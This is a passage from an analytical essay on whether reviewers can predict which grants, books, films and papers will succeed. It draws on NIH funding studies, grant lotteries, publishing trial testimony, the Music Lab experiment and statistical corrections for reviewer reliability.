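The stimulus grants come closest to a test of how weak proposals turn out, but they went to near misses, which reviewers had liked. NHLBI, the heart institute, planned to use the money for applications between the 15.1 and 25th percentiles, and up to the 35th for early-career researchers. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) compared 2,790 stimulus projects from across NIH with 9,866 regular projects that had answered the same calls for proposals. The stimulus projects produced fewer highly cited papers, and each project's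 most cited paper earned 13.8% fewer citations per dollar.

The passed-over proposals that received stimulus funding did worse on average than regular projects, but they were no more likely to produce zero publications. If reviewers were mainly good at spotting projects that will fail, the stimulus projects should have failed more often. The regular projects' advantage was in big successes, which reviewers supposedly can't foresee. However, the proposals with fatal flaws may all have been much further down the list, in which case this comparison couldn't have included them.

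Park and colleagues also found that the gap almost disappeared once they controlled for features such as team size, recent funding and the institution's record of winning grants. Panels may have been rewarding large, well-funded laboratories and adding little of their own, but the control for team size probably removes some of the success the panels were trying to predict. The researchers measured team size by counting the authors on a project's later publications, and a project that publishes more will tend to have more authors.

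There is almost no evidence on how well reviewers predict outcomes for small companies seeking NIH money. Gowder describes a comparison of 479 regular awards with 19 stimulus awards, in which the regular winners did about as well or slightly better, but 19 companies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The best evidence that reviewers can identify weak proposals comes from the Canadian inventions, where discouraged ideas reached the market far less often than encouraged ones, though the gap was much smaller in the later sample. The Danish finding that specialist reviewers were most accurate about proposals they disliked also fits this claim. Li and Agha's few grants with scores worse than 50 are evidence against it because they did surprisingly well, but NIH staff had picked those grants by hand.

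Reviewers can probably reject the worst proposals, if only because some plans obviously won't work. But for research grants, this claim has been tested less than the claim that reviewers cannot rank good proposals. Researchers could test it with startups by comparing companies that officials judged unfundable with companies that were ranked but not funded. Neither group got the money, so the award could not explain any difference in later sales or investment.

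### A lottery above a quality bar

If reviewers can reject weak proposals but can't rank good ones, a funder could stop asking them to rank. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH reviewers identify the top 20% of applications and that NIH then choose among them at random or according to its own priorities.

Some funders already draw lots among applications that pass an initial review. New Zealand's Health Research Council began doing this in 2013 with its Explorer Grants. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences in the UK, adopted the method in 2022 for its Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000. Academic experts first assess, much as usual, whether each application meets a threshold, according to the British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023). Schulz (2024), writing for the grants-software company SmartyGrants,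 also lists the Volkswagen Foundation, the Austrian Science Fund and the Swiss National Science Foundation, which uses lots to break ties.

A lottery also gives researchers a randomised trial of funding. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 winners and losers of the New Zealand draw for an average of 3.8 years. In a statement from HERC, Oxford's health economics centre, team member Philip Clarke called the results inconclusive on whether funding affects later output. Even a clear result would not have shown whether lotteries choose well, because the trial compared people who won funding with people who didn't. Testing that would require comparing projects chosen by lot with projects chosen by rank.

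The British results so far mostly concern who applies and who wins. The British Academy's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* (2025) describes greater ethnic and institutional diversity among applicants and winners, and an extension of the trial to 2028. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes over the same years may have contributed. They also do not show whether the research is better or worse.

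The Academy's chief executive reported greater acceptance among rejected applicants under its lottery, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). This is early evidence against the common objection that scientists and the public won't trust a funder that chooses by lottery. Applicants may find it easier to accept bad luck than a judgment that their idea wasn't good enough. Still, the grants are small, and people may feel differently about a lottery that decides whether a laboratory survives.

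Another objection is that applicants will put less effort into their proposals, since they gain nothing from being far above the bar. The British Academy partly intended this, because it wanted to save time for applicants as well as assessors. If the last month of polishing only moves a proposal from the 12th percentile to the 9th, science loses little when people skip it, but some of that effort may go into improving the experiment. A lottery also gives people a reason to submit more proposals, because each one that clears the bar is another chance of funding. About 500 more people a year have applied to the Academy's scheme since the change, which is good for access but adds to the reviewing that the lottery was supposed to reduce.

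The bar for entering the lottery is also arbitrary, because reviewers who can't tell the 9th percentile from the 11th presumably can't tell the 19th from the 21st either. The lottery only moves the arbitrary line, but it does lower the stakes there. If half the pool wins, a proposal that just misses the bar loses a 50% chance of a grant, whereas one that just misses the cut-off under strict ranking loses the grant itself.

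The most serious objection is that small gains add up over many grants. Suppose a funder can afford half of the grants in Fang and colleagues' sample. If it funds the half with the better scores instead of drawing lots, the average score improves by about five percentile points. At 9.6 citations a point, that is 48 more citations per grant, or 48,000 over a thousand grants. The average grant in Li and Agha's full sample had 291 citations, so the gain is around 16%, or about 8% using their estimate with every control in place. That's a lot to give up if the funder has already paid for the scores. A lottery needs to offset that loss through cheaper reviews, less time spent on applications or fairer access, or else give better-scored proposals better odds.

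A funder could test whether reviewers can rank good proposals by assigning some of its competitions to a lottery and others to ranking. But citations vary so much that detecting a difference of 48 citations per grant would take roughly 2,500 grants in each group, and the New Zealand trial had only 88 researchers.

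## The case that success is settled after acceptance: books, films and journal papers

Reviewers might rank good proposals poorly because they misjudge them, or because the events that decide the outcome haven't happened yet. Many people in publishing and film believe the second explanation. They think a book sells because the author writes it well, the publisher promotes it at a good moment, and readers buy what other readers are buying. On this view, an editor holding a proposal can't see any of these things, so a more skilled editor wouldn't predict sales much better.

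### What publishers said in court

The 2022 trial over Penguin Random House's attempt to buy Simon & Schuster produced unusually detailed evidence on how publishers forecast sales. The government argued that the merger would lower advances, the money authors get up front against future royalties. It focused on "anticipated top-selling books", which it defined as those with advances of at least $250,000. That argument works only if publishers can anticipate top sellers, so the companies had a strong reason to say they can't.

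Bertelsmann, Penguin Random House, ViacomCBS and Simon & Schuster's *Defendants' Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* includes testimony from Brian Tart, who runs the Viking imprint. Tart said his team didn't expect much from the novel *Where the Crawdads Sing* and made no bid. Putnam, another Penguin Random House imprint, bought it for a mid-six-figure sum and first printed 25,000 copies, too few for the author to earn back her advance. Then the actress Reese Witherspoon picked it for her book club, and it went on to sell about 10 million copies in the US. Tart also passed on Marie Kondo's *The Life-Changing Magic of Tidying Up*, which sold millions.

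These stories show that good editors can miss enormous hits, but not how often, because nobody testifies about the books they turned down that went on to sell badly. *Crawdads* is also a mixed example. An editor at Putnam loved the manuscript and ran up and down the halls telling colleagues about it, so she evidently saw promise in the text, though she couldn't have predicted the book club's role.

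Missing one hit can matter more than being right about hundreds of ordinary books. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the top 4% of profitable titles generate 60% of profitability. Since about 35 in 100 books make a profit, about 14 books in every 1,000 generate that 60%. Penguin Random House's chief executive compared publishers to angel investors, who back many young companies and expect a few to pay for the rest. Most of the investments are fairly small. At Gallery, a Simon & Schuster imprint, 65% of books cost less than $50,000 to acquire, according to Locus' *PRH and S&S Merger Trial* (2022).

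Madeline McIntosh, who ran Penguin Random House's US business, testified that unexpected best sellers account for most of its profit. That could be true even if publishers were quite good at predicting sales. If every publisher can see that a book will sell, they bid against each other until most of the expected profit goes to the author. The books left to make large profits are the ones that surprised everyone.

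Witnesses on both sides agreed that some authors' sales are predictable. One agent said that with Michelle Obama or the thriller writer James Patterson, "you know it's going to be a top seller". But an editor could make that forecast from the author's name without opening the manuscript. Such forecasts are also sometimes wrong. McIntosh said her company had made "many very painfully expensive bets on celebrities" whose books didn't sell.

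### Do bigger advances go to books that sell more?

An advance reflects a publisher's forecast of a book's sales, so it should be possible to check advances against actual sales. The obvious check is whether a book "earns out", meaning that its royalties exceed the advance, and most books don't. Hachette's chief executive said that about half of its books do, but the government's economist said that more than 85% of contracts with advances of at least $250,000 never earn out.

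Earning out is a poor test of publishers' forecasts, because a book can make money without doing so. Suppose a publisher pays a $250,000 advance for a book and sells it only as a $30 hardback. The standard royalty is 10% on the first 5,000 copies, 12.5% on the next 5,000 and 15% after that, so the book earns out at about 58,000 copies. Publishers begin to profit on most books at around 70% of earn-out, which here means about 41,000 copies. The publisher would therefore make money if the book sold 50,000 copies, even though it wouldn't have earned out.

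Bidding wars inflate advances too. In one auction, seven rounds of bidding raised the highest offer from $300,000 to $1.5 million, though the book presumably hadn't changed. The editor who most overestimates a book is the most likely to win it, so winning bids would tend to disappoint even if editors' forecasts were right on average. Publishers also sometimes pay for things other than expected sales, such as a long relationship with an author. Publishers Weekly reports that McIntosh, when asked about a $4 million advance that didn't earn out, acknowledged that factors beyond the profit and loss statement can influence an acquisition.

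Comparing sales of books with different advances is a better test. The court found that books with higher advances tend to sell more copies, and the companies didn't dispute this. The government said that 90% of books that publishers bought for less than $250,000 sell fewer than 2,000 copies. The judge called publishers' sales estimates "reasonably reliable" and rejected the claim that publishers can't anticipate top sellers.

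Her other reasons were weaker. She noted that publishers estimate sales for every book before making an offer, but that doesn't show the estimates are accurate. She also noted that several editors often want the same book. They may be seeing the same merits, but some editors raise their forecasts when rivals bid, so part of the agreement comes from editors watching one another. Finally, she pointed to the companies' profits, but a large part of a big publisher's income comes from old books that keep selling.

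Even the link between advances and sales may exist partly because publishers do more to sell the books with higher advances. The government's economist calculated that the two companies spent under $10,000 on average marketing a book with an advance below $250,000, and between $40,000 and $90,000 on one with a higher advance. Publishers also print more copies of books they expect to do well and send more of them to reviewers. If a book gets a publicist and a tour because its editor is optimistic, good sales don't prove that the editor was right about the text.

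The defendants replied that marketing doesn't follow the advance. They said publishers settle their marketing plans close to publication, often six weeks before, once staff have read the finished book. At Simon & Schuster the sales force rarely knows what the company paid for a book. Both accounts could be true, since people who liked a proposal will often like the book. But each side's account of marketing weakened its own argument about prediction. The government wanted to show that publishers can spot top sellers, but its marketing figures suggest that publishers partly create them. The publishers wanted to show the opposite, but if marketing has nothing to do with advances, the fact that high advances go with high sales is better evidence that publishers can spot top sellers.

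### The same songs with eight audiences

A trial can't show how much of a book's success is due to luck, because each book comes out only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem with songs in an experiment usually known as Music Lab, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They gave the same songs to several separate audiences.

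The researchers built a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by bands they had never heard of. Over two experiments, 14,341 people took part, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. The site randomly assigned each person to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. They chose songs to play, rated each from one to five stars, and could then download it.

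People in the social influence condition did the same, but they also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site randomly assigned them to one of eight "worlds", and each person saw only the counts from their own world. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

Since the assignment was random, the eight audiences had essentially the same tastes. If a song became a hit in one world and flopped in another, the difference had to come from chance in the early downloads and from later visitors following them, rather than from the song or the kind of people who heard it.

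In the first experiment, the site showed the songs in a grid, in a different random order for each person, so the download counts were easy to ignore. In the second, it listed them in one column with the most downloaded at the top.

The researchers measured a song's success by its share of all downloads in its world. To measure unpredictability, they averaged the difference in the song's share across all 28 possible pairs of the eight worlds. If a song had 6% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another, the difference for that pair would be four percentage points. For comparison, they randomly split the independent group in half 1,000 times and measured the difference in the song's share between the halves.

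A song's success varied more between the social worlds than between halves of the independent group, and it varied most in the second experiment. In all eight worlds of both experiments, popular songs also took a larger share of downloads, and unpopular songs a smaller share, than when people chose alone.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent condition, and better songs still did better on average. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

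This limits what any reviewer could foresee. The independent group was a better reviewer than any a publisher could hire, because it was a large sample of the real audience responding to the finished product. Even someone who knew its verdict exactly couldn't have said which songs would win in a particular world. The researchers suggest that experts fail to predict hits for this reason, and not because they are incompetent.

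Which songs were hardest to predict depended on how the researchers measured success. When they ranked songs by popularity, the middling ones varied most in rank between worlds, which fits the view that reviewers can reject the worst proposals but can't put the rest in order. When they looked at shares of downloads, the best songs were the least predictable. Similarly, an excellent editor might know that a book will do well but not whether it will sell 50,000 copies or five million, and most of the profit depends on that difference.

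The second experiment probably overstates how much people follow each other's tastes. It put popular songs at the top of the page, where people would have found them first even if they didn't care what others liked. This hardly matters for predicting sales, since bookshops also put best sellers at the front.

In a later experiment in the same kind of market, *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers inverted the songs' true popularity, so that the least popular songs looked like the favourites, and 12,207 people then listened and downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs eventually recovered. This supports the suspicion that publishers create some of their own best sellers, but suggests that they can't do it with just any book.

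Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and news coverage. But real markets also have famous authors and sequels, which make sales easier to predict and which Music Lab deliberately left out. The limit also applies only where an audience decides the outcome. Citations may work a little like downloads, since scientists often find papers through other people's references, but whether a drug lowers blood pressure doesn't depend on how many people have already taken it.

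### What a script adds to fame and budget

Several studies suggest that people and statistical models can predict a film's takings from its script to a modest extent, which would be impossible if takings depended only on audiences copying one another. But a famous writer or a large budget could explain the same results, so the important test is how well the script predicts takings after controlling for both.

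In *From Story Line to Box Office* (2007), Eliashberg, Hui and Zhang tried to predict a film's return on investment from its story alone. They could find only 52 scripts for their 281 films, so they used "spoilers", detailed plot summaries that viewers write after seeing a film. Judges read each summary and answered 22 questions, such as whether the hero was sympathetic and whether the ending was logical. Software counted words and measured features of the writing. The researchers trained a model on 200 of the films and tested it on the other 81.

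The model correctly predicted whether a film's return would be above or below the median 61.7% of the time, against about 50% for guessing. With only 81 films, luck could just about explain that gap. The model's above-median predictions were more accurate, with 16 of 22 correct, but it missed 25 other films with above-median returns.

The model accounted for 48% of the variation in returns among the films used to train it, after a logarithmic adjustment to reduce the influence of extreme hits. On new films, its squared errors were only 9% smaller than those from predicting the average every time. The gap illustrates why a model's fit to old data is a poor guide to how well it predicts. Still, small improvements in prediction can be worth a lot of money. The 30 test films the model ranked highest would have returned 5.1% as a group, while 30 chosen at random lost 18.6% on average.

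The reliance on spoilers written by fans is a serious weakness, because people who enjoyed a film may describe it differently. Two of the three most relevant predictors were the share of passive sentences and the number of sentences, which depend on the fan's writing as much as on the film's plot. However, Eliashberg and colleagues did find that, for films where they had both the spoiler and the script, these measures correlated between the two.

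They dealt with this problem in a second study, Eliashberg, Hui and Zhang (2010), *Green-lighting Movie Scripts*, which used the shooting scripts and production budgets of 200 films. For the films used to fit the model, budget alone accounted for 48% of the variation in box-office revenue, again on a logarithmic scale, and adding the script raised this to 66%. Adding the script also improved predictions for films the model hadn't seen, but by less. On a typical film, the version with the script gave about 9% more probability to the actual revenue than the budget-only version did.

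So the text improves a little on a prediction from budget alone. It may improve even less on one that also accounts for fame, because the model had no information about the stars, the director or the writer. Films with longer titles tended to earn more, for example, and some of those may have been instalments of well-known series. But controlling for budget could hide some real foresight, because studios give more money to scripts they believe in, so the budget already reflects part of their judgment. A shooting script is also a later document than the one a studio first considers, and all 200 scripts had become films, so the study can't show whether the model would recognise a script that nobody should make.

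The price a studio pays for a script also reflects its judgment of the script. Goetzmann, Ravid and Sverdlove (2013), in *The Pricing of Soft and Hard Information*, found that buyers paid more for screenplays that became more successful films. But the price also reflects the writer's reputation, and a studio that has paid a lot for a script has more reason to promote the film, so this is weaker evidence that buyers can predict success by reading a script than it first appears.

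Luo, Macher and Wahlen (2021), in *Judgment Aggregation in Creative Production*, come closer to isolating what readers see in a script. They studied the Black List, an annual ranking of unproduced scripts based on anonymous nominations from film executives. Listed scripts were substantially more likely to become films than unlisted scripts with similar observable characteristics. Publicity from the list could explain that result by itself, but among scripts that became films, the listed ones also earned more at the box office for a given level of investment. The executives therefore seem to have known something that neither the writer's record nor the budget captured, and their judgment may have been useful partly because the list combined many people's opinions.

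Books are harder to assess because the best-known forecasting model makes little use of the text. In *Success in Books*, Wang, Yucesoy and colleagues (2019) predicted sales before publication from information such as the publisher, the author's earlier sales and how well known the author was. The publisher was a strong predictor in every genre. Earlier sales mattered most for thrillers and mysteries, while the author's public visibility mattered more for literary fiction. The study shows that sales are partly predictable before anyone has reviewed the book, but it didn't test whether an editor's reading of the manuscript would improve the prediction. The publisher's effect is also hard to interpret, since a large publisher may choose better books or just market them better.

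### The papers three medical journals turned down

Journal editors judge finished work, which is easier than judging a proposal. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. Most rejected papers eventually appeared in other journals, so the researchers could compare their citations with those of accepted papers, which isn't possible in studies of funded grants.

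On average, the editors and reviewers judged fairly well. Papers that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than papers rejected after review. Papers that reviewers scored lower also received fewer citations, among both accepted and rejected papers.

But of the 808 manuscripts that were eventually published, the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited. Editors had rejected 12 of those without sending them to reviewers.

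That result shows that the editors had no obvious talent for finding exceptional papers, but not that they were worse than chance. The journals accepted only about 6% of submissions, so most papers of any kind were bound to be rejected. If the editors had picked the same number at random from the 808, they would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. However, none of the accepted papers reached the top 14 despite the extra readers that publication in a famous journal brings.

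Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. An editor of a general medical journal wants papers that its readers can use, and may reject a specialised paper even knowing that specialists will cite it heavily. Authors may also have improved their papers after rejection, in which case the editors never saw the version that became famous.

Li and Agha found that NIH panels were slightly better at predicting big hits than ordinary citations, so the medical journals' record may not hold for every kind of reviewer. Still, that record makes it hard to blame missed breakthroughs entirely on the uncertainty of research. Unlike a grant panel, which has to guess what an experiment will find, these editors had the findings in front of them and still turned down the papers that other scientists would cite most.

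## How much of the weak correlation comes from the way it is measured

Among the grants NIH has funded, review scores and later citations have a correlation of about 0.1. People who trust review often reply that data like these would understate any reviewer's accuracy. NIH learns outcomes almost only for proposals that scored well, the scores come from a few people who often disagree, citations are a doubtful measure of importance, and winning a grant changes what the applicants achieve. Standard statistical corrections for some of these problems raise the estimated correlation, but each depends on assumptions that people could reasonably doubt.

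### Outcomes for the best-scored proposals only

Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, illustrate range restriction with an example from pilot training. Scores on a screening test by the psychologist Robert Thorndike had a correlation of 0.64 with finishing the course. Among the 13% of applicants with the best scores, the correlation was only 0.18. The test was as good as before, but these applicants' scores were too similar for the differences between them to explain much of who passed.

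The usual correction starts from the idea that outcomes rise with scores along the same straight line everywhere. If so, looking only at the top of the range doesn't change the slope, but it does narrow the spread of scores, and the correlation falls as a result. To reverse this, researchers calculate

R = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

where r is the correlation among funded projects, R is the correlation to expect among all applicants, and u is the standard deviation of all the scores divided by the standard deviation of the funded projects' scores.

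Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and a funder supports the top fifth. The standard deviation of the funded projects' scores is then 0.47 times that of the whole pool, so u, the ratio of the pool's standard deviation to theirs, is about 2.14. If the correlation among funded projects (r) is 0.10, the estimated correlation across the whole pool (R) is 0.214 / √(1 + 0.01 × 3.57), or about 0.21. Scores would then account for about 4% of the variation in outcomes across the whole pool, compared with 1% among funded projects.

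Besides a straight line, the formula assumes that outcomes scatter equally widely around that line at every score, and that the funder chose by score alone. NIH doesn't choose by score alone. Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that runs most of its reviews, examined 39,337 new R01 applications from 2007 and 2008. NIH funded at least 95% of those in the top 10 percentiles, 57% of those between 15 and 20, and about 6% of those between 30 and 35. About 15% of the funded projects would not have been funded if NIH had gone strictly by score. If staff picked the best of the poorly scored applications, as Li and Agha inferred, that would flatten the line, and the formula can't correct for it.

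The formula gives too low a figure even for the pilots. Applied to the correlation of 0.18 among the top 13%, it gives about 0.39, but the true figure is 0.64. One reason may be that the formula assumes equal scatter at every score. Finishing a course is a yes-or-no outcome, so the scatter can't be equal if nearly all the high scorers finish. The top group may also have had too few pilots for a precise figure.

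The corrected correlation also depends on the scale of the scores. Fang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.09 among grants in the top 20 percentiles. If citations change linearly with scores that follow a bell curve, the correction raises this to 0.19 for all applicants. But percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the spread among all applicants is about five times the spread among the top 20 percentiles. If citations change linearly with percentile, the correction gives about 0.4. That can't be right, because at 9.6 citations a point, a project at the 90th percentile would collect 768 fewer citations than one at the 10th, and the average grant in Li and Agha's sample had only 291. A correlation near 0.2 is more believable, though it is still a guess about proposals that nobody carried out.

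Range restriction also weakens one argument that reviewers can't rank good proposals. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) suggests, as one possible reading of the NIH studies, that panels can identify the top 2% and the underperformers but can't predict results for proposals between the 2nd and 20th percentiles. But even if reviewers were equally good at every level, with an overall correlation of 0.19, the correlation among proposals in that range would be only about 0.06 because their scores are so similar.

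When a funder has to choose between proposals as close as the 9th and 12th percentiles, the low correlation is the relevant one, and correcting it for the narrow range of scores would be a mistake.

### Reviewers who disagree

In the classic experiment on disagreement between reviewers, published in 1981, Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon took 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), half of them funded, from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. They sent each one to about four new reviewers. The new average ratings correlated with the original ones at 0.60 to 0.66. Harnad (1985) describes and criticises the experiment in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*.

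Cole and colleagues then ranked the 50 proposals in each field twice, once by each set of ratings. About a quarter were in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other, which they called reversals of NSF's decision. Since chance alone would produce 50% reversals, they concluded that whether a proposal is funded depends about half on the proposal and the applicant, and about half on which reviewers it happens to get.

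Harnad objects, correctly, that the reversals add nothing to the correlations. If ratings are normally distributed, correlations of 0.60 to 0.66 imply that 27% to 30% of proposals will move between the top and bottom halves of the ranking, so "a quarter reversed" is a more alarming way to report a moderately high correlation. No one at NSF made a second decision, either. NSF's programme directors also read the reviewers' comments, and the share of proposals that deserve money isn't exactly half.

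Harnad also points out that more reviewers would have raised the correlation. In solid-state physics, where proposals were rated on a scale from 10 to 50, the variance was about 24 between proposals and about 49 between reviewers of the same proposal. A single reviewer's reliability is the proposals' share of the total variance, 24 / (24 + 49), or 0.33. Averaging four reviewers' ratings divides the 49 by four, which raises the reliability to 0.67. The averages of two separate groups of four reviewers should also correlate at 0.67, and the actual correlation was 0.62.

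The Spearman-Brown formula does the same calculation from the reliability of one reviewer, ρ:

reliability of k reviewers = k × ρ / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

If one reviewer's reliability, ρ, is 0.2, the average score of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.6 / 1.4, or 0.43, and the average of ten has a reliability of 2 / 2.8, or 0.71. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, show how to convert reliability into the percentage of wrong choices. When a funder picks the top fifth of proposals using three such reviewers, about 47% of its choices don't belong in the true top fifth. With ten reviewers this falls to about 31%, and with a lottery it would be 80%. These are minimum error rates, because they assume that the average score of infinitely many reviewers would be exactly right.

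Reliability at NIH may be much lower. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied NIH's review process and had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications. They found no agreement on quality in either the scores or the written critiques. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

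Discussion among reviewers does not necessarily make scores more reliable. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between individual reviewers started at 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels reached 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. The reviewers had persuaded others on their own panel, but a different panel would have given the applications quite different scores.

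But NIH had funded all 25 applications, some of them after revision, so range restriction affects this experiment too. When every proposal is good, the proposals differ less in quality, while reviewers' errors stay about as large. Reliability then falls towards zero even if the same reviewers could easily tell a good proposal from a bad one.

In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used a somewhat wider range of proposals. They asked 412 scientists to review 48 proposals, half of which NIH had turned down at first and later funded in revised form. Each proposal got about 26 reviews. They estimate a reliability of 0.2 with three reviewers and 0.5 with 12, which implies about 0.08 with one. The reviewers didn't discuss the proposals, and the sample still had no really weak ones.

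*Why do reviewers disagree?*, which covers proposals in general and not just funded ones, puts the reliability of a single review between 0.18 and 0.29 at four Norwegian funders. So 0.2 seems reasonable for all the proposals a funder receives, but it is probably too high for the best of them.

Low reliability weakens the correlation between scores and outcomes. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

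observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of outcomes)

The correlation in the range example was 0.21. If we assume for now that the outcomes contain no error, and three reviewers' scores have a reliability of 0.43, then perfectly reliable scores would have a correlation of 0.21 / √0.43, or 0.32. Scores from ten reviewers would have a correlation of about 0.27.

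The 0.32 overstates how well the funder's panel predicts outcomes, though, because it describes the combined judgment of an unlimited number of similar reviewers, and the panel has three. Range restriction makes a panel's predictions look less accurate than they are, whereas disagreement between reviewers makes its decisions worse.

The formula also counts every disagreement as error. Harnad thinks some disagreement is healthy and informative, which seems right. If one reviewer notices a flaw in the statistics and another knows that a rival laboratory has already run the experiment, their scores may differ a lot even though both points are true. In the Norwegian data, reviewers chosen for their expertise disagreed about 15% more than the model would otherwise predict, yet the Danish study by Franzoni and colleagues found that the reviewers closest to a topic predicted best. High agreement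 can be misleading too. In the study by Forscher and colleagues, reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because anyone can count publications. Reaching a reliability of 0.5 on a proposal's significance would take 17 to 21 reviewers.

In Norway, adjusting for each reviewer's usual severity reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%, so training harsh reviewers to be kinder wouldn't help much. Most of the disagreement came from particular reviewers reacting differently to particular proposals, so the dependable remedy is to average more reviewers' scores.

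The panels of about ten that Gallo and colleagues studied should have produced fairly reliable average scores, yet those scores left most of the differences in citations unexplained. Panel members usually met in the same room, according to *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, so their scores weren't independent. Still, disagreement between reviewers is unlikely to be the main reason their forecasts missed.

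### Citations as a yardstick

Lindner and Nakamura also argue that citations are a poor measure of scientific impact. Scientists often cite papers to persuade readers, and they leave out most of the relevant work. They cite large, statistically significant results much more than equally relevant results that are small or null. Even studies with more than 1,000 citations often turn out to be wrong. If a panel sensibly backs a careful trial that shows a popular treatment doesn't work, anyone judging the panel by citations could count that decision as a mistake.

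Noise in citations could explain a lot of the weak correlation. Suppose half of the variation in citations reflects importance and the rest is random. The 0.32 above then becomes 0.32 / √0.5, or 0.45. If only a fifth reflects importance, it becomes about 0.7, which would make reviewers look excellent. A low enough share would make almost any positive correlation look impressive, and nobody knows the right share because finding it would require a better measure of importance to compare citations with.

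Flaws in citations as a measure can also make reviewers seem better at prediction than they are. Random noise tends to weaken a correlation, but a fashionable topic might attract both a good score and many citations. A panel would then appear to foresee importance when it merely shares other scientists' tastes. Lindner and Nakamura reasonably conclude that correlations between scores and citations aren't valid tests of peer review, but these correlations could overstate reviewers' foresight as well as understate it.

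This correction mostly doesn't apply to books and films. A publisher wants sales, and sales figures measure them well. Chance can decide which of two equally good books becomes a hit, as it did for many of the songs in Music Lab. An editor who chose the book that failed still made a wrong forecast, and better measurement wouldn't change that.

A grant's citations also come from a project that differs slightly from the one the panel scored. After the review, NIH negotiates with applicants, who can correct a weak design or drop an unnecessary experiment. NIH also gives less money and time than applicants ask for, and Lindner and Nakamura found the biggest reductions among projects with worse scores. The corrections would help those projects but the reductions would hurt them, so it's hard to say whether the changes strengthen or weaken the correlation.

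### When approval changes the outcome

Researchers could address range restriction by following the rejected proposals as well. Li and Agha avoided this because the money itself improves the winners' results.

Howell's study of energy startups shows how misleading the comparison can be. The award itself raised the chance of later venture capital from 10% to 19%. If 15% of applicants win, roughly the rate in a competition with ten applicants and one or two awards, the correlation between winning and raising venture capital would be about 0.10 even if the officials had no foresight. A researcher who ignored the effect of the money could report this as modest predictive validity.

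Howell separated the effect of the award from the officials' foresight by looking at applicants near the cutoff. The lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser are usually similar, so a sudden jump in outcomes between them probably comes from the award. Foresight should appear as a gradual slope on each side of the jump. For example, if the officials could tell which companies were more promising, losers near the cutoff should have done better than losers far below it, even though none of them received the money. Howell found the jump but no slope. With 5,021 applications, she would probably have detected a slope as strong as the one in the NIH data.

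Threshold studies can still be misleading, because the jump measures the effect of funding on applicants near the line. A brilliant project far above it might have found other funding anyway. The slope among rejected applicants can also be partly an effect of funding, because some revise their proposals and win later, as half of those in Forscher and colleagues' experiment did. If the rejected applicants nearest the line are the most likely to try again, they will do better for reasons that have little to do with reviewers' ability to predict outcomes.

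This method is also harder to use with research grants than with companies, because a rejected applicant's later papers may be about something else.

### Picking the best of ten

Whatever the right correlation is, a funder needs to know how much better its projects will be for using the scores. Put scores and outcomes into standard units, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the relationship is a straight line, a proposal with a score of z has an expected outcome of r × z. Now take the best-scored of N proposals. Its expected score is the expected maximum of N scores, so

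expected gain = r × (expected maximum of N scores)

The table gives the gain over picking a proposal at random, in standard deviations of the outcome. For ten normally distributed scores, the expected maximum is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

| Number of proposals | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.7 | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 1.08 | 1.54 |
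| 100 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 2.51 |

The gain from using review to select projects is proportional to r, not R². Reviewers whose scores have a correlation of 0.1 with outcomes account for only 1% of the variation, but they deliver 10% of the gain that perfect reviewers would. Citing a tiny R² as proof that review is worthless therefore understates its value.

This works even when outcomes, like citations, aren't normally distributed. The standard deviation among the grants Li and Agha studied was 574 citations, so a gain of 0.15 standard deviations is worth nearly 90 citations on average. That average depends heavily on a few grants with very many citations. Even if outcomes were normally distributed, the best-scored of ten proposals would beat any particular one of the other nine only about 55% of the time.

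Most funders pick many proposals at once. The top fifth of normally distributed scores average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, so funding them raises the expected outcome by 1.40 × r standard deviations. That gain is 0.29 with three reviewers and a correlation of 0.21, and 0.38 with ten reviewers and a correlation of 0.27. Using ten reviewers increases the gain by about 30% for more than three times the reviewing. That could easily be worth it for a grant of $2 million but probably isn't for one of £10,000.

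Reading more proposals has diminishing returns. Going from ten to 100 raises the gain by about 63%, so a funder that could double its reviewers' correlation would do better to work on that. With only one proposal, as in most plan approval, the expected maximum is zero, so there is no gain.

### Whether the line bends

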